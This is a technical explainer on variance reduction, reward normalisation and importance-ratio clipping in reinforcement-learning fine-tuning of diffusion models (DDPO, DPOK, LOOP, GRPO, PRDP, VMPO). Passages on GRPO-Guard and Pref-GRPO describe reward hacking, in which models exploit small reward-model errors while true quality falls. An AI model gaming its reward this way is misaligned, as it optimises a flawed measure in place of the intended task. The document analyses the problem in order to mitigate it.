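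When Xu and colleagues replaced the noisy estimate with the lower-variance alternative but kept the weights that the theory prescribes for each step, training became unstable and eventually failed. With different weights, training on the lower-variance estimate converged much faster than training on the noisy one.

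## How much do baselines and reward normalisation help?

Subtracting a baseline removes the variance that comes from the constant part of the reward. In the example with 16,384 coordinates and a constant of $C = 10$, it lowers the ratio $R$ from about 1.65 million to 16,385, a hundredfold reduction. The remaining 16,385 comes from the number of dimensions, and no constant baseline can reduce it.

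Fine-tuning methods differ in how they choose the baseline to subtract from the reward. Some also divide the result by a standard deviation, which can change what the model learns.

### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Let $b(x_t, c)$ be any function of the prompt and the current noisy image. Its contribution to the expected gradient at step $t$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\big[b(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big]
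&= \mathbb E_{x_t,c}\left[b(x_t,c)\int \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,dx_{t-1}\right] \\
&= \mathbb E_{x_t,c}\big[b(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta 1\big] = 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Once $x_t$ and $c$ are fixed, $b$ is a constant, so it comes out of the integral over the next image. The remaining integral is of a density, so it equals 1 for any weights and its gradient is zero. We can therefore replace $r$ with $r - b(x_t,c)$ at every step without changing the expected gradient, even if $b$ is a poor guess or differs between steps.

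The baseline must not depend on $x_{t-1}$ or on anything that follows from it. In the extreme case $b = r$, every estimate is zero. The proof also relies on the gradient of an exact log-density, which some alternative training targets do not use.

### The best constant baseline

Write $s$ for the parameter score of a whole trajectory, the sum of its step terms, and $g$ for the true gradient. With a constant baseline $b$, the variance of one estimate, summed over all parameters, is

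$$\mathbb E\big[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2\big] - \|g\|^2.$$

Only the first term contains $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb E\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

The constant baseline $b^*$ that minimises variance is an average of the reward that gives more weight to trajectories whose score vectors $s$ have larger norms. Any other constant baseline $b$ adds $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb E\|s\|^2$ to the variance.

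The plain average reward can differ noticeably from the optimal baseline $b^*$. Suppose the score is a standard normal variable $Z$ and the reward is $Z^2 + Z$, so the true gradient is 1. The variance of the gradient estimate is 17 with no baseline, 12 with the average reward of 1 as the baseline, and 8 with $b^* = 3$. Subtracting the average can even increase the variance. If the reward is $3 - Z^2$, the average is 2 but $b^*$ is 0, so subtracting the average raises the variance from 6 to 10.

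The difference between $b^*$ and the average reward probably matters much less for images. It equals the covariance of $r$ and $\|s\|^2$, divided by $\mathbb E\|s\|^2$. If each of $d$ coordinates has its own parameter, $\|s\|^2$ barely varies relative to its mean, and the difference is at most $\sqrt{2/d}$ times the standard deviation of the reward. For 16,384 coordinates, that is 1.1% of the standard deviation. Shared weights make $\|s\|^2$ more variable in a real network, so the difference could be larger, but nobody seems to treat it as a priority. In a doctoral thesis, Gupta derives a closed-form optimal baseline for learning recommendations from logged data, then uses a plain average of rewards for diffusion models.

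### A learned value function

DPOK trains a second network to approximate the value function

$$V(x_t,c) = \mathbb E\big[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t,c\big],$$

by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the final reward. The update then uses $r(x_0,c) - V(x_t,c)$ at each step.

Subtracting the value function does not in general minimise the variance of the gradient estimate, although Fan and colleagues write that it will. For one step considered alone, with score $s_t$, the best baseline is $\mathbb E[r\|s_t\|^2\mid x_t,c]\,/\,\mathbb E[\|s_t\|^2\mid x_t,c]$. This equals the value function only if the reward and the squared length of the score are uncorrelated, given $x_t$ and $c$.

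Still, a good value function can do something that a constant can't. It knows how well the trajectory has gone so far, and so it stops a late step from getting credit for the luck of an earlier one. Take the chain of $T$ equal steps with one shared parameter. At $\theta = 0$ its value function is $x_t + C$, and subtracting it lowers the variance from 2, the figure with the best constant, to

$$\frac12 + \frac{3}{2T},$$

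or 0.53 at $T = 50$. It also cancels the variance due to a random starting point. If every step has its own parameter, $R$ falls from 51 to 26.5.

These figures assume a perfect value function. A learned one has to predict the final image's reward from a latent that may be mostly noise. It also needs its own training. For the larger prompt sets, DPOK used a separate learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and batches of 256. Prediction errors add variance to the gradient estimate but do not bias it, as long as the network was not trained on the trajectories it is scoring.

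On the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding the value function raised DPOK's final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.60. On the 183 DrawBench prompts, training with the value function reached a higher reward in less time. These are large gains for a small change to the algorithm, but the ImageReward and aesthetic figures come from a single prompt. Fan and colleagues also report rewards but not gradient variance, so it is an inference that the gains come from lower variance.

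### A running average for each prompt

DDPO normalises rewards without a second network. Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. They liken this to using a value function, although it depends only on the prompt and not on $x_t$.

It deals well with prompts of different difficulty. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, it reduces the variance from 11 to 2, while subtracting the overall mean didn't reduce it at all. It requires storing a few numbers per prompt.

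The weakness is that a prompt has to come up often. With 256 images per iteration and 398 animals, each animal averages about 0.64 images per iteration, so collecting ten rewards for one animal takes about 16 iterations. By then the model has changed and the oldest rewards are out of date.

### Comparing images for the same prompt

The other way to estimate a prompt's average reward is to generate $K$ images for it at once. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the baseline for image $i$ is the average reward of the other images in its group:

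$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

The images are independent, so $b_i$ does not depend on the noise in trajectory $i$, and the gradient stays unbiased. Computing $b_i$ requires no network, and all the rewards come from the current model.

Suppose that the score is $Z$, the reward is $Z + 10$, and there are 24 images. Without a baseline, one estimate has a variance of 102 and the average of 24 has a variance of $102/24 = 4.25$. With the leave-one-out baseline, the constant cancels:

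$$r_i - b_i = Z_i - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{j\neq i}Z_j = \frac{24}{23}\,(Z_i - \bar Z),$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average over all 24. The averaged estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24}\frac{24}{23}\,(Z_i-\bar Z)\,Z_i = \frac{1}{23}\sum_{i=1}^{24}(Z_i-\bar Z)^2,$$

which is the ordinary sample variance of $Z$. Its expected value is 1, the true gradient, and its own variance is $2/23 \approx 0.087$. That is 49 times lower than before. Knowing the true average reward would give $2/24 \approx 0.083$, so having to estimate it costs only 4%.

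In this example, $K$ images with a leave-one-out baseline work as well as $K-1$ images with a perfect constant baseline. Losing one image matters little when $K = 24$, but it is half of the batch when $K = 2$.

Large groups have a cost of their own, because a batch of fixed size then covers fewer prompts. Let $v$ be the variance of the true gradient between prompts and $w$ the variance of one image's estimate when the prompt's average reward is known. With $N$ images in groups of $K$, the batch gradient has a variance of

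$$\frac{K}{N}\left(v + \frac{w}{K-1}\right),$$

which is smallest at $K = 1 + \sqrt{w/v}$. If $v = 4$, the best group size is 6 for $w = 100$ and 65 for $w = 16{,}384$. Groups of 24 are ideal when $w$ is about 530 times $v$. Nobody can read these two numbers off a real model in advance, but the formula explains why large groups suit a problem in which most of the noise comes from individual images.

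### What LOOP found

Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) combined the leave-one-out baseline with DDPO's importance ratios and clipping in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, and called the result LOOP (leave-one-out PPO). They fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2's denoising network on T2I-CompBench, which tests, among other things, whether each object in an image has the right colour, shape or texture. The table gives average rewards on held-out prompts, over three runs for each fine-tuned model.

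| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture | Numeracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.458 | – |
| REINFORCE | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 | – | – |
| REINFORCE with each prompt's average reward as baseline | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 | – | – |
| DDPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 0.510 | 6.68 |
| LOOP, $K=2$ | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 | 0.507 | 6.73 |
| LOOP, $K=3$ | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 | 0.524 | 7.12 |
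| LOOP, $K=4$ | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.542 | 7.71 |

The baseline helped REINFORCE surprisingly little. It improved the training curves, but on held-out prompts it helped only with texture. The colour score fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs.

LOOP with four images per prompt was clearly better than DDPO. But the comparison used the same number of prompts for both methods, so this version of LOOP generated four times as many images. Much of its advantage may come from averaging over more samples. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the additional sampling time.

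They were surprised that $K = 2$ did no better than DDPO. The calculation above suggests this is because two images with a leave-one-out baseline are worth about one image with a good estimate of the average reward, which DDPO's running mean already provides.

A smaller experiment on the aesthetic task tested the baselines more directly. The leave-one-out baseline consistently reached higher rewards than the running mean, and the gap widened later in training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that older rewards make the running mean less accurate as the model changes, which is plausible. Out-of-date rewards do not bias the gradient, though Gupta and colleagues say they may, because those rewards are independent of the new noise given the current weights. A stale average only increases the variance.

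The paper's proof that LOOP has lower variance than PPO wrongly divides the variance by $K^2$. Averaging $K$ independent terms divides it by $K$, and the terms here aren't quite independent, since each reward also appears in the other images' baselines. In the worked example, the correct factor is $1/(K-1)$. In the thesis version, Gupta measured the variance of the training rewards and found that it fell as $K$ rose. This is consistent with the claim but is not a measurement of gradient variance.

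### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Flow-GRPO takes its advantages from GRPO, which Shao and colleagues developed for language models in 2024. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) gives the advantage in Flow-GRPO as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over the whole group, including image $i$. This differs from leave-one-out in two ways.

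Including an image in its own baseline breaks the condition for an unbiased gradient, and Gupta and colleagues reject the plain group mean for that reason. The bias is harmless, though. Since

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(r_i - b_i),$$

the gradient has exactly the same direction as with leave-one-out and is $23/24$ as long when $K = 24$. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

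Dividing by the standard deviation is more serious. If $g_c$ is the true gradient for prompt $c$ and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, then with large groups the expected update is approximately

$$\mathbb E_c\left[\frac{g_c}{\sigma_c}\right] \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb E_c[g_c].$$

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose images get similar rewards. Suppose that half of the prompts have a gradient of 3 and half have a gradient of $-1$, so the average is 1. If their rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the normalised gradients are 3 and $-5$, and their average is $-1$. The update would then lower the expected reward. Drawing more samples would not fix this, because the method is optimising something other than the expected reward.

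For a pass-or-fail reward we can write down what it optimises. If a prompt passes with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

In the limit of large groups, a prompt that passes 1% of the time gets five times the weight of one that passes half the time. With 24 images per group, it gets about 2.3 times the weight. Extra weight on difficult prompts may be desirable, but a prompt that already passes 99% of the time gets the same extra weight.

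Normalisation means the same learning rate can work for rewards on different scales, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch has the same benefit and does not reweight prompts within the batch. According to *CANDOR* (2026), Flow-GRPO's code subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, with $10^{-4}$ added. The usual formula for Flow-GRPO is therefore misleading about the divisor, which affects the objective. DDPO divides by each prompt's own running standard deviation, so it does reweight prompts.

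| Design | Subtracts | Divides by | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | Learned $V(x_t,c)$ | Nothing | A second network to train |
| DDPO | Running mean for the prompt | Running standard deviation for the prompt | Needs recurring prompts; reweights them |
| RLOO and LOOP | Average of the other images in the group | Nothing | Fewer prompts in each batch |
| GRPO, usual formula | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Fewer prompts in each batch; reweights them |

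### Groups with equal or nearly equal rewards

If every image in a group gets the same reward, the normalised reward is $0/0$. Implementations add a small number to the denominator, which makes the result zero, so the group has no effect on the update. A leave-one-out baseline also gives zero. For a prompt that the model always passes, this is better than using the raw reward, which would reinforce random noise.

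If the model passes a difficult prompt only 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 images contain no success, and the computation used to generate those groups is wasted.

Nearly equal rewards are a bigger problem for GRPO. In a group of two, the normalised advantages are $+1$ and $-1$ whether the rewards differ by 0.5 or by 0.001 (ignoring the small number in the denominator). *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". Reward models often give almost the same score to similar images generated from the same prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies these meaningless differences, and the diffusion model learns to exploit them. To avoid this, *Pref-GRPO* bases the reward on pairwise preferences between images instead of separate scores.

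The argument seems right to methodologists who accept that reward models make errors. If two images are equally good, any difference between their scores is error, and GRPO gives that error as much influence as a real difference in quality.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the expected value of the normalised advantage. This value contains a harmless factor of $(K-1)/K$ and a factor of one over the standard deviation, which can greatly exaggerate the advantage. The paper recommends filtering out prompts whose rewards hardly vary, using reward models that discriminate better, and adjusting the standard deviation term. It also tests a version without that term. Gupta and colleagues leave the term out of LOOP too, citing research on language models. In a small test on the aesthetic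 reward, LOOP finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps a normalisation for each group but changes its form. If $A_i$ is the advantage before rescaling, it uses

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{\left(\sum_{k=1}^K |A_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}, \qquad 0 < p \le 2.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the standard method, up to a constant. A smaller $p$ gives more weight to groups in which a few images stand out. For 24 images and $p = 1$, the advantages are 2.5 times larger overall when one image beats 23 equal ones than when the group splits evenly into good and bad. This is meant to avoid weak, averaged updates late in training, to which *Neighbor GRPO* attributes generic faces in portraits. But multiplying all the advantages in a group by a constant leaves $A_i'$ unchanged for any $p$, so tiny differences in reward still have as much influence as large ones.

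### Do these methods work with many prompts?

DPOK and DDPO trained on at most a few hundred prompts. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues found that DDPO became unstable with many more. They trained on over 100,000 prompts for 1,000 rounds, with 64 prompts per round and eight images per prompt. That is 64,000 prompt draws, so most prompts would come up at most once and a per-prompt running average would have almost no history.

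Their alternative turns reward fine-tuning into a regression problem. It starts from the earlier formula for the optimum $p^*$ under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, applied to whole trajectories and written with logarithms:

$$\log\frac{p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0,c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c),$$

where $Z(c)$ is a normalising constant that no program can compute. It is the same for every image of a given prompt, however, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for one trajectory from the equation for another. If $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio on the left with the current model in place of $p^*$, the loss for two trajectories $a$ and $b$ is

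$$\left(\ell_\theta^a - \ell_\theta^b - \frac{r^a - r^b}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

The model learns to predict the difference in reward between two trajectories from their probabilities. Deng and colleagues prove that only the optimal model has zero loss on every pair. They also limit how far each update can move the log-ratios, because without this limit the images soon turned into noise.

The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a separate training run for each reward. HPSv2 is an earlier version of the preference predictor HPSv3.

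| Training prompts | Test prompts | Reward | Base model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | The same | HPSv2 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| 45 | The same | PickScore | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
| Over 100,000 | 500 of the same | HPSv2 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
| Over 100,000 | 500 of the same | PickScore | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
| Over 100,000 | 500 new ones from users | HPSv2 | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 |
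| Over 100,000 | 500 new ones from users | PickScore | 0.2082 | 0.1992 | 0.2344 |

DDPO and PRDP performed similarly when trained on 45 prompts. When trained on over 100,000, DDPO scored below the model it started from and sometimes produced meaningless noise, while PRDP improved on that model for both the training prompts and new ones.

This is strong evidence against that version of DDPO at scale, but not against the score-function estimator. Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million prompts with a score-function gradient, although they added the ordinary diffusion loss to keep training stable. PRDP is also closer to the estimator than it looks. Differentiating its loss on fresh samples gives

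$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\Big[\big(r^a - \beta\ell_\theta^a\big) - \big(r^b - \beta\ell_\theta^b\big)\Big]\,(s^a - s^b),$$

where $s^a$ and $s^b$ are the parameter scores of the two trajectories. Apart from a constant factor, a step that reduces this loss is the leave-one-out update for a group of two, with the KL penalty included in the reward. The same holds for larger groups when the loss averages over all pairs. DDPO's collapse may therefore have more to do with its per-prompt statistics or its lack of a KL penalty. PRDP and leave-one-out part ways only when the program uses the same batch for a second update.

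## How can old samples be reused without destabilising training?

Generating each image in a batch takes dozens of network evaluations, so discarding the batch after one small update is wasteful. DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$ has to do this because its formula is an expectation over trajectories from the current model, and after one update the stored trajectories come from a slightly different model. DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$ uses importance ratios to account for the difference, so it can make several updates before generating new images.

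### The exact correction

We can calculate an expectation under one distribution $p$ from samples of another, $q$, by giving each sample the weight $p/q$:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[f(x)] = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right].$$

This works as long as $q$ can produce everything that $p$ can. Let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the weights that generated the batch, and let

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

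be the importance ratio for one denoising step. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the ratio for a trajectory is the product of its step ratios. With advantage $A$, the exact gradient at the current weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E_{\text{old}}\left[\Big(\prod_{s=1}^{T}\rho_s\Big)\,A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

The trouble is the variance of the product. Suppose the update has moved the mean of one step by $u$ standard deviations, so $u = \|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}\|/\sigma_t$. If $z$ is the component of the sampler's noise in the direction of the shift, then

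$$\rho_t = \exp\!\big(uz - u^2/2\big), \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

If an update shifts the mean of a Gaussian denoising step by $u$ standard deviations, the importance ratio for that step has mean 1 and variance $\exp(u^2)-1$ under the old sampler. For $u = 0.5$ the variance is a harmless 0.28. But if all 50 steps of a sampler shift by that amount, the product of their ratios has a variance of $\exp(50\times 0.25)-1$, or about 268,000. Half of the trajectories then have weights below 0.002, and about one trajectory in 5,000 carries half of the total weight. A batch of 256 will usually contain none of these high-weight trajectories, so the estimate is nearly always much too small and occasionally enormous.

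A shift of $u = 0.5$ also changes the picture very little. If it is spread evenly over the 16,384 numbers in a latent image, it moves each one by 0.4% of the noise's standard deviation.

Using fewer steps would not help much. Xu and colleagues derive the ratio for a whole path in continuous time, and in their formula the sum of the $u^2$ terms tends to

$$\int_0^1 \frac{(1+\eta_t)^2}{2\eta_t}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|\Delta v\|^2\,dt,$$

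where $\Delta v$ is the change in the network's predicted velocity and $\eta_t$ sets the sampler's noise. The total depends on how far the model has moved, and it settles to a fixed value as the steps shrink. It grows without limit as $\eta_t$ goes to zero, so a nearly deterministic sampler makes old samples almost useless for this purpose.

### One ratio per step

DDPO and DPOK avoid the product by giving each step only its own ratio:

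$$\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\left[A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

This is DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$. At $u = 0.5$, each weight has a variance of 0.28 instead of 268,000, but the estimate is biased because the term for step $t$ measures the effect of changing that step while the old model still takes all the others. When $\theta = \theta_{\text{old}}$, every ratio is 1 and the formula matches the true gradient, but the two diverge as $\theta$ moves away from $\theta_{\text{old}}$.

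Both papers write the formula as an equality, but the equality holds only at the old weights. Black and colleagues do note that the formula becomes inaccurate if the model moves too far from those weights.

The two-step chain shows the size of the bias. Suppose we draw samples at $\theta_{\text{old}} = 0.5$, update to $\theta = 0.5875$, and want the gradient at the new $\theta$ without drawing new samples.

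| Correction | Expected gradient estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| One ratio per step | 0.88 |
| Product of both ratios | 1.10 (the true value) |

Correcting the estimate with the step ratios removes about two-thirds of its shortfall, leaving it 20% too small. That is accurate enough for another update in the same direction, but the error will grow if training continues on the same batch.

### PPO's clipped objective

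Since the estimate is reliable only near the old weights, the program needs a way to stop the model moving far on one batch. Both papers borrow clipping from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each stored step with advantage $A$ and clip range $\delta$, PPO maximises this objective:

```
ratio     = exp(logp_new - logp_old)
plain     = ratio * A
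limited   = clip(ratio, 1 - delta, 1 + delta) * A
objective = min(plain, limited)
```

The first line calculates $\rho_t$ from the new and old log-probabilities. The program stored the old one during sampling, so it doesn't need to keep the old network in memory. The second line is the ordinary objective, whose gradient is the term in DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$, because $\rho_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta\rho_t$. The third line replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of the interval, which is a constant and so has zero gradient. The last line takes the lower of the two values.

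| | Ratio below $1-\delta$ | Ratio inside the interval | Ratio above $1+\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Zero |
| Negative advantage | Zero | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |

Once a good image's step has become more than $1+\delta$ times as likely as when it was sampled, it no longer contributes a gradient that would raise its probability further. If the step has become less likely, perhaps because of updates for other images, the gradient remains and can raise its probability again.

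The minimum preserves this second case. The formula that Fan and colleagues give for DPOK has no minimum, only the gradient of the clipped ratio, which is zero on both sides of the interval. If a good step's ratio had drifted below $1-\delta$, its own sample would then contribute no gradient to raise it.

Clipping removes a sample's contribution to the gradient, but other samples still change the same weights, so the clipped sample's ratio can still move further out of range. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Each new batch also comes with a new $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so clipping limits the movement per round but not the total distance from the pretrained model, which a KL penalty is meant to limit.

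### Why is the clip range so small?

The two papers chose the same clip range but reused their samples very differently.

| Setting | DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$ | DPOK |
|---|---|---|
| New images per round | 256 | 10 |
| Updates per round | 4 | 5 |
| Clip range | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Limit on gradient norm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$ hardly reuses samples. Each update uses a different 64 images, so each image is used only once, and the last 64 come from the model as it was three updates earlier. DPOK makes one update for every two images it generates, compared with one for every 64 in DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$.

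In the earlier comparison, DDPO's learning rate was thirty times DPOK's, but DDPO also makes fewer updates. Over 20,000 images, it makes about 313 and DPOK makes 10,000. AdamW, the optimiser in both papers, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per update. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives 0.094 for DDPO and 0.1 for DPOK, so the difference in learning rates doesn't explain DDPO's higher scores very well.

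The limit on the gradient norm is a separate safeguard. If a batch's gradient is longer than the limit, the program scales it down to the limit without changing its direction, so that one batch cannot cause a very large update.

A clip range of $10^{-4}$ looks very strict compared with PPO's usual value of about 0.2. Black and colleagues say only that they needed a very small range compared with standard reinforcement learning tasks. With the true ratio, a shift of a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation would reach the clipping limit, so nearly every step would leave the interval after the first update.

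Hugging Face's DDPO code averages the log-density over the 16,384 latent coordinates, which probably explains why the limit is as small as $10^{-4}$. A limit of $10^{-4}$ on the averaged log-ratio is a limit of about 1.64 on the true one. The true ratio can therefore be anywhere between 0.19 and 5.1, which is looser than PPO's usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2. Neither 2023 paper mentions averaging, so it is only an inference that their own experiments used it.

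Averaging also removes almost all of the correction, since a true ratio of 5 becomes 1.0001, and multiplying a gradient by 1.0001 barely changes it. The result is effectively the uncorrected estimate from slightly old samples (the "None" row in the table for the two-step chain), with a rule for when to stop using a sample. That may be adequate for four updates but would be risky for forty.

The program also needs to calculate the ratio precisely. In the standard 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.001, so a ratio of 1.0001 rounds to exactly 1. The final calculation therefore needs 32-bit numbers, even if the network runs in 16 bits.

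### GRPO-Guard's diagnosis

*GRPO-Guard* examined the ratios that arise when Flow-GRPO trains a flow-matching model. Wang and colleagues found that their mean was consistently below 1 and that their spread differed greatly between steps. Both problems follow from the log-ratio,

$$\log\rho_t = uz - \frac{u^2}{2}.$$

The second term lowers the log-ratio whichever way the mean has moved, so steps with positive advantages seldom reach the upper clipping limit, while steps with negative advantages often fall below the lower one. As a result, clipping limits updates from low-reward images much more than updates from high-reward ones.

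The spread depends on the noise level. In Flow-GRPO, $u$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$ for equal step sizes and the same change in the network's output, where $t = 1$ is pure noise. The table gives the calculated share of ratios outside the interval if $u = 1$ at $t = 1/2$, using the log-ratio averaged over 16,384 coordinates and a clip range of $10^{-4}$.

| Time $t$ | Shift $u$ | Above the upper limit | Below the lower limit |
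|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (mostly noise) | 0.33 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.4% | 57% |
| 0.1 (nearly finished) | 3 | 2.0% | 83% |

At most about 3.5% of the ratios would exceed the upper limit, whatever the size of the shift. This estimate assumes that the sampled noise is independent of the update. Real updates move towards the noise that produced good images, so somewhat more of the steps for those images should reach the upper limit. But the imbalance is large, and one clip range can't suit every step.

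Two details of the diagnosis need correcting. First, a true importance ratio has a mean of exactly 1, although a typical ratio is lower. Xu and colleagues note that the ratios of whole paths average 1 but are below 1 with high probability in high-dimensional latent spaces. Averaging over coordinates does bring the mean below 1, because it replaces the ratio with a root of the ratio, and this could account for the measured shift. Second, language models have a negative shift too, because the expected log-ratio is minus a KL divergence for any two distributions. Wang and colleagues contrast the shift with language models, whose probabilities are for discrete tokens, but diffusion differs in how strongly the shift depends on the noise schedule.

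### GRPO-Guard's correction

Instead of tuning a clip range for every step, *GRPO-Guard* changes the ratio. It adds back the quadratic term and multiplies by the standard deviation of the step's noise, here $\sigma_t$:

$$\log\hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{u^2}{2}\right) = \|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}\|\,z.$$

The new log-ratio is centred on zero, so a shift in the mean is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Its spread no longer contains $1/\sigma_t$, so in the table's example the ninefold difference in $u$ between $t = 0.9$ and $t = 0.1$ would disappear, and the same clip range would restrain both steps equally.

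The result is better thought of as a measure of how far the step has moved towards or away from its sampled noise, on a scale that suits clipping. It is no longer an importance ratio, because its expected value is above 1 and it does not convert an average over old samples into an average over new ones. The extra factor of $\sigma_t$ also changes how much each step contributes to the gradient, and *GRPO-Guard* adds a further reweighting to even out the contributions.

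Removing the quadratic term may matter as much as centring the ratio. The term is multiplied by the advantage, so it adds $-Au^2/2$ to the objective. For a good image, where the advantage is positive, this discourages the model from moving away from the old one. For a bad image, where the advantage is negative, it rewards moving away in any direction. An ablation by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. With the same noise-based gradient estimate, training was unstable when they kept a quadratic term multiplied by the advantage and worked well when they dropped the term.

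Wang and colleagues show training curves in which Flow-GRPO's training reward keeps rising while a separate quality score falls steadily. With *GRPO-Guard*, the quality score stays stable at a similar training reward. They report less over-optimisation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and on FLUX.1-dev, another flow-matching model, with rewards for text rendering, GenEval and PickScore. They consider faulty clipping the root cause of the reward hacking in Flow-GRPO. That seems too strong, because better clipping does not correct the reward's errors, though it could make the model slower to exploit them.

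### Can the objective do without the ratio?

Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, propose a loss that in principle has the same solution whichever model generated the samples. They call the method VMPO, for variance minimisation policy optimisation. It uses a different weight from PPO's:

$$w_t = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_{t-1})/\beta\big)}{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}.$$

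The numerator is the pretrained model's probability, tilted towards high rewards, as in the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. The loss is half the variance of the log-weights,

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_{h}\big(\log w_t\big),$$

where $h$ is the distribution that produced the samples. If the model matches the tilted target, the weight is the same constant for every sample and the variance is zero.

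In the earlier example, the pretrained model makes two images equally often, their rewards differ by 0.2, and $\beta = 0.1$, so their log-weights differ by 2 at the start. This difference vanishes when the model makes the higher-scoring image $e^2$ times as often as the other, whether the batch contains equal numbers of the two or nine times as many of one. Ou and colleagues prove that, on fresh samples, the gradient of the loss equals that of the usual objective with a KL penalty.

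PRDP rests on the same principle. The average squared difference over all pairs in a group is twice the group's variance, so PRDP minimises the variance of the log-weights for whole trajectories. VMPO works with one step at a time, using the bound

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T \log w_t\Big) \le T\sum_{t=1}^T \operatorname{Var}(\log w_t).$$

It also trains a small network $M_\phi(t)$ to predict the mean log-weight, and minimises the squared distance from that prediction.

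The difficulty is estimating $r(x_{t-1})$, the reward of an unfinished image. One version, VMPO-R2G, gives every step an equal share of the final reward. The other, VMPO-Diff, predicts the finished image at each step, scores the prediction, and credits the step with the change in score. Because both are approximations, the guarantee about old samples does not fully hold. With VMPO-R2G, for example, the final reward still depends on how the old model completed the image.

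The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a separate training run for each reward. DreamSim, a model of visual similarity, measures diversity, and higher scores mean more diversity.

| Method | HPSv2, trained on HPSv2 | Diversity | ImageReward, trained on ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.237 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
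| VMPO-R2G | 0.272 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| VMPO-Diff | 0.282 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

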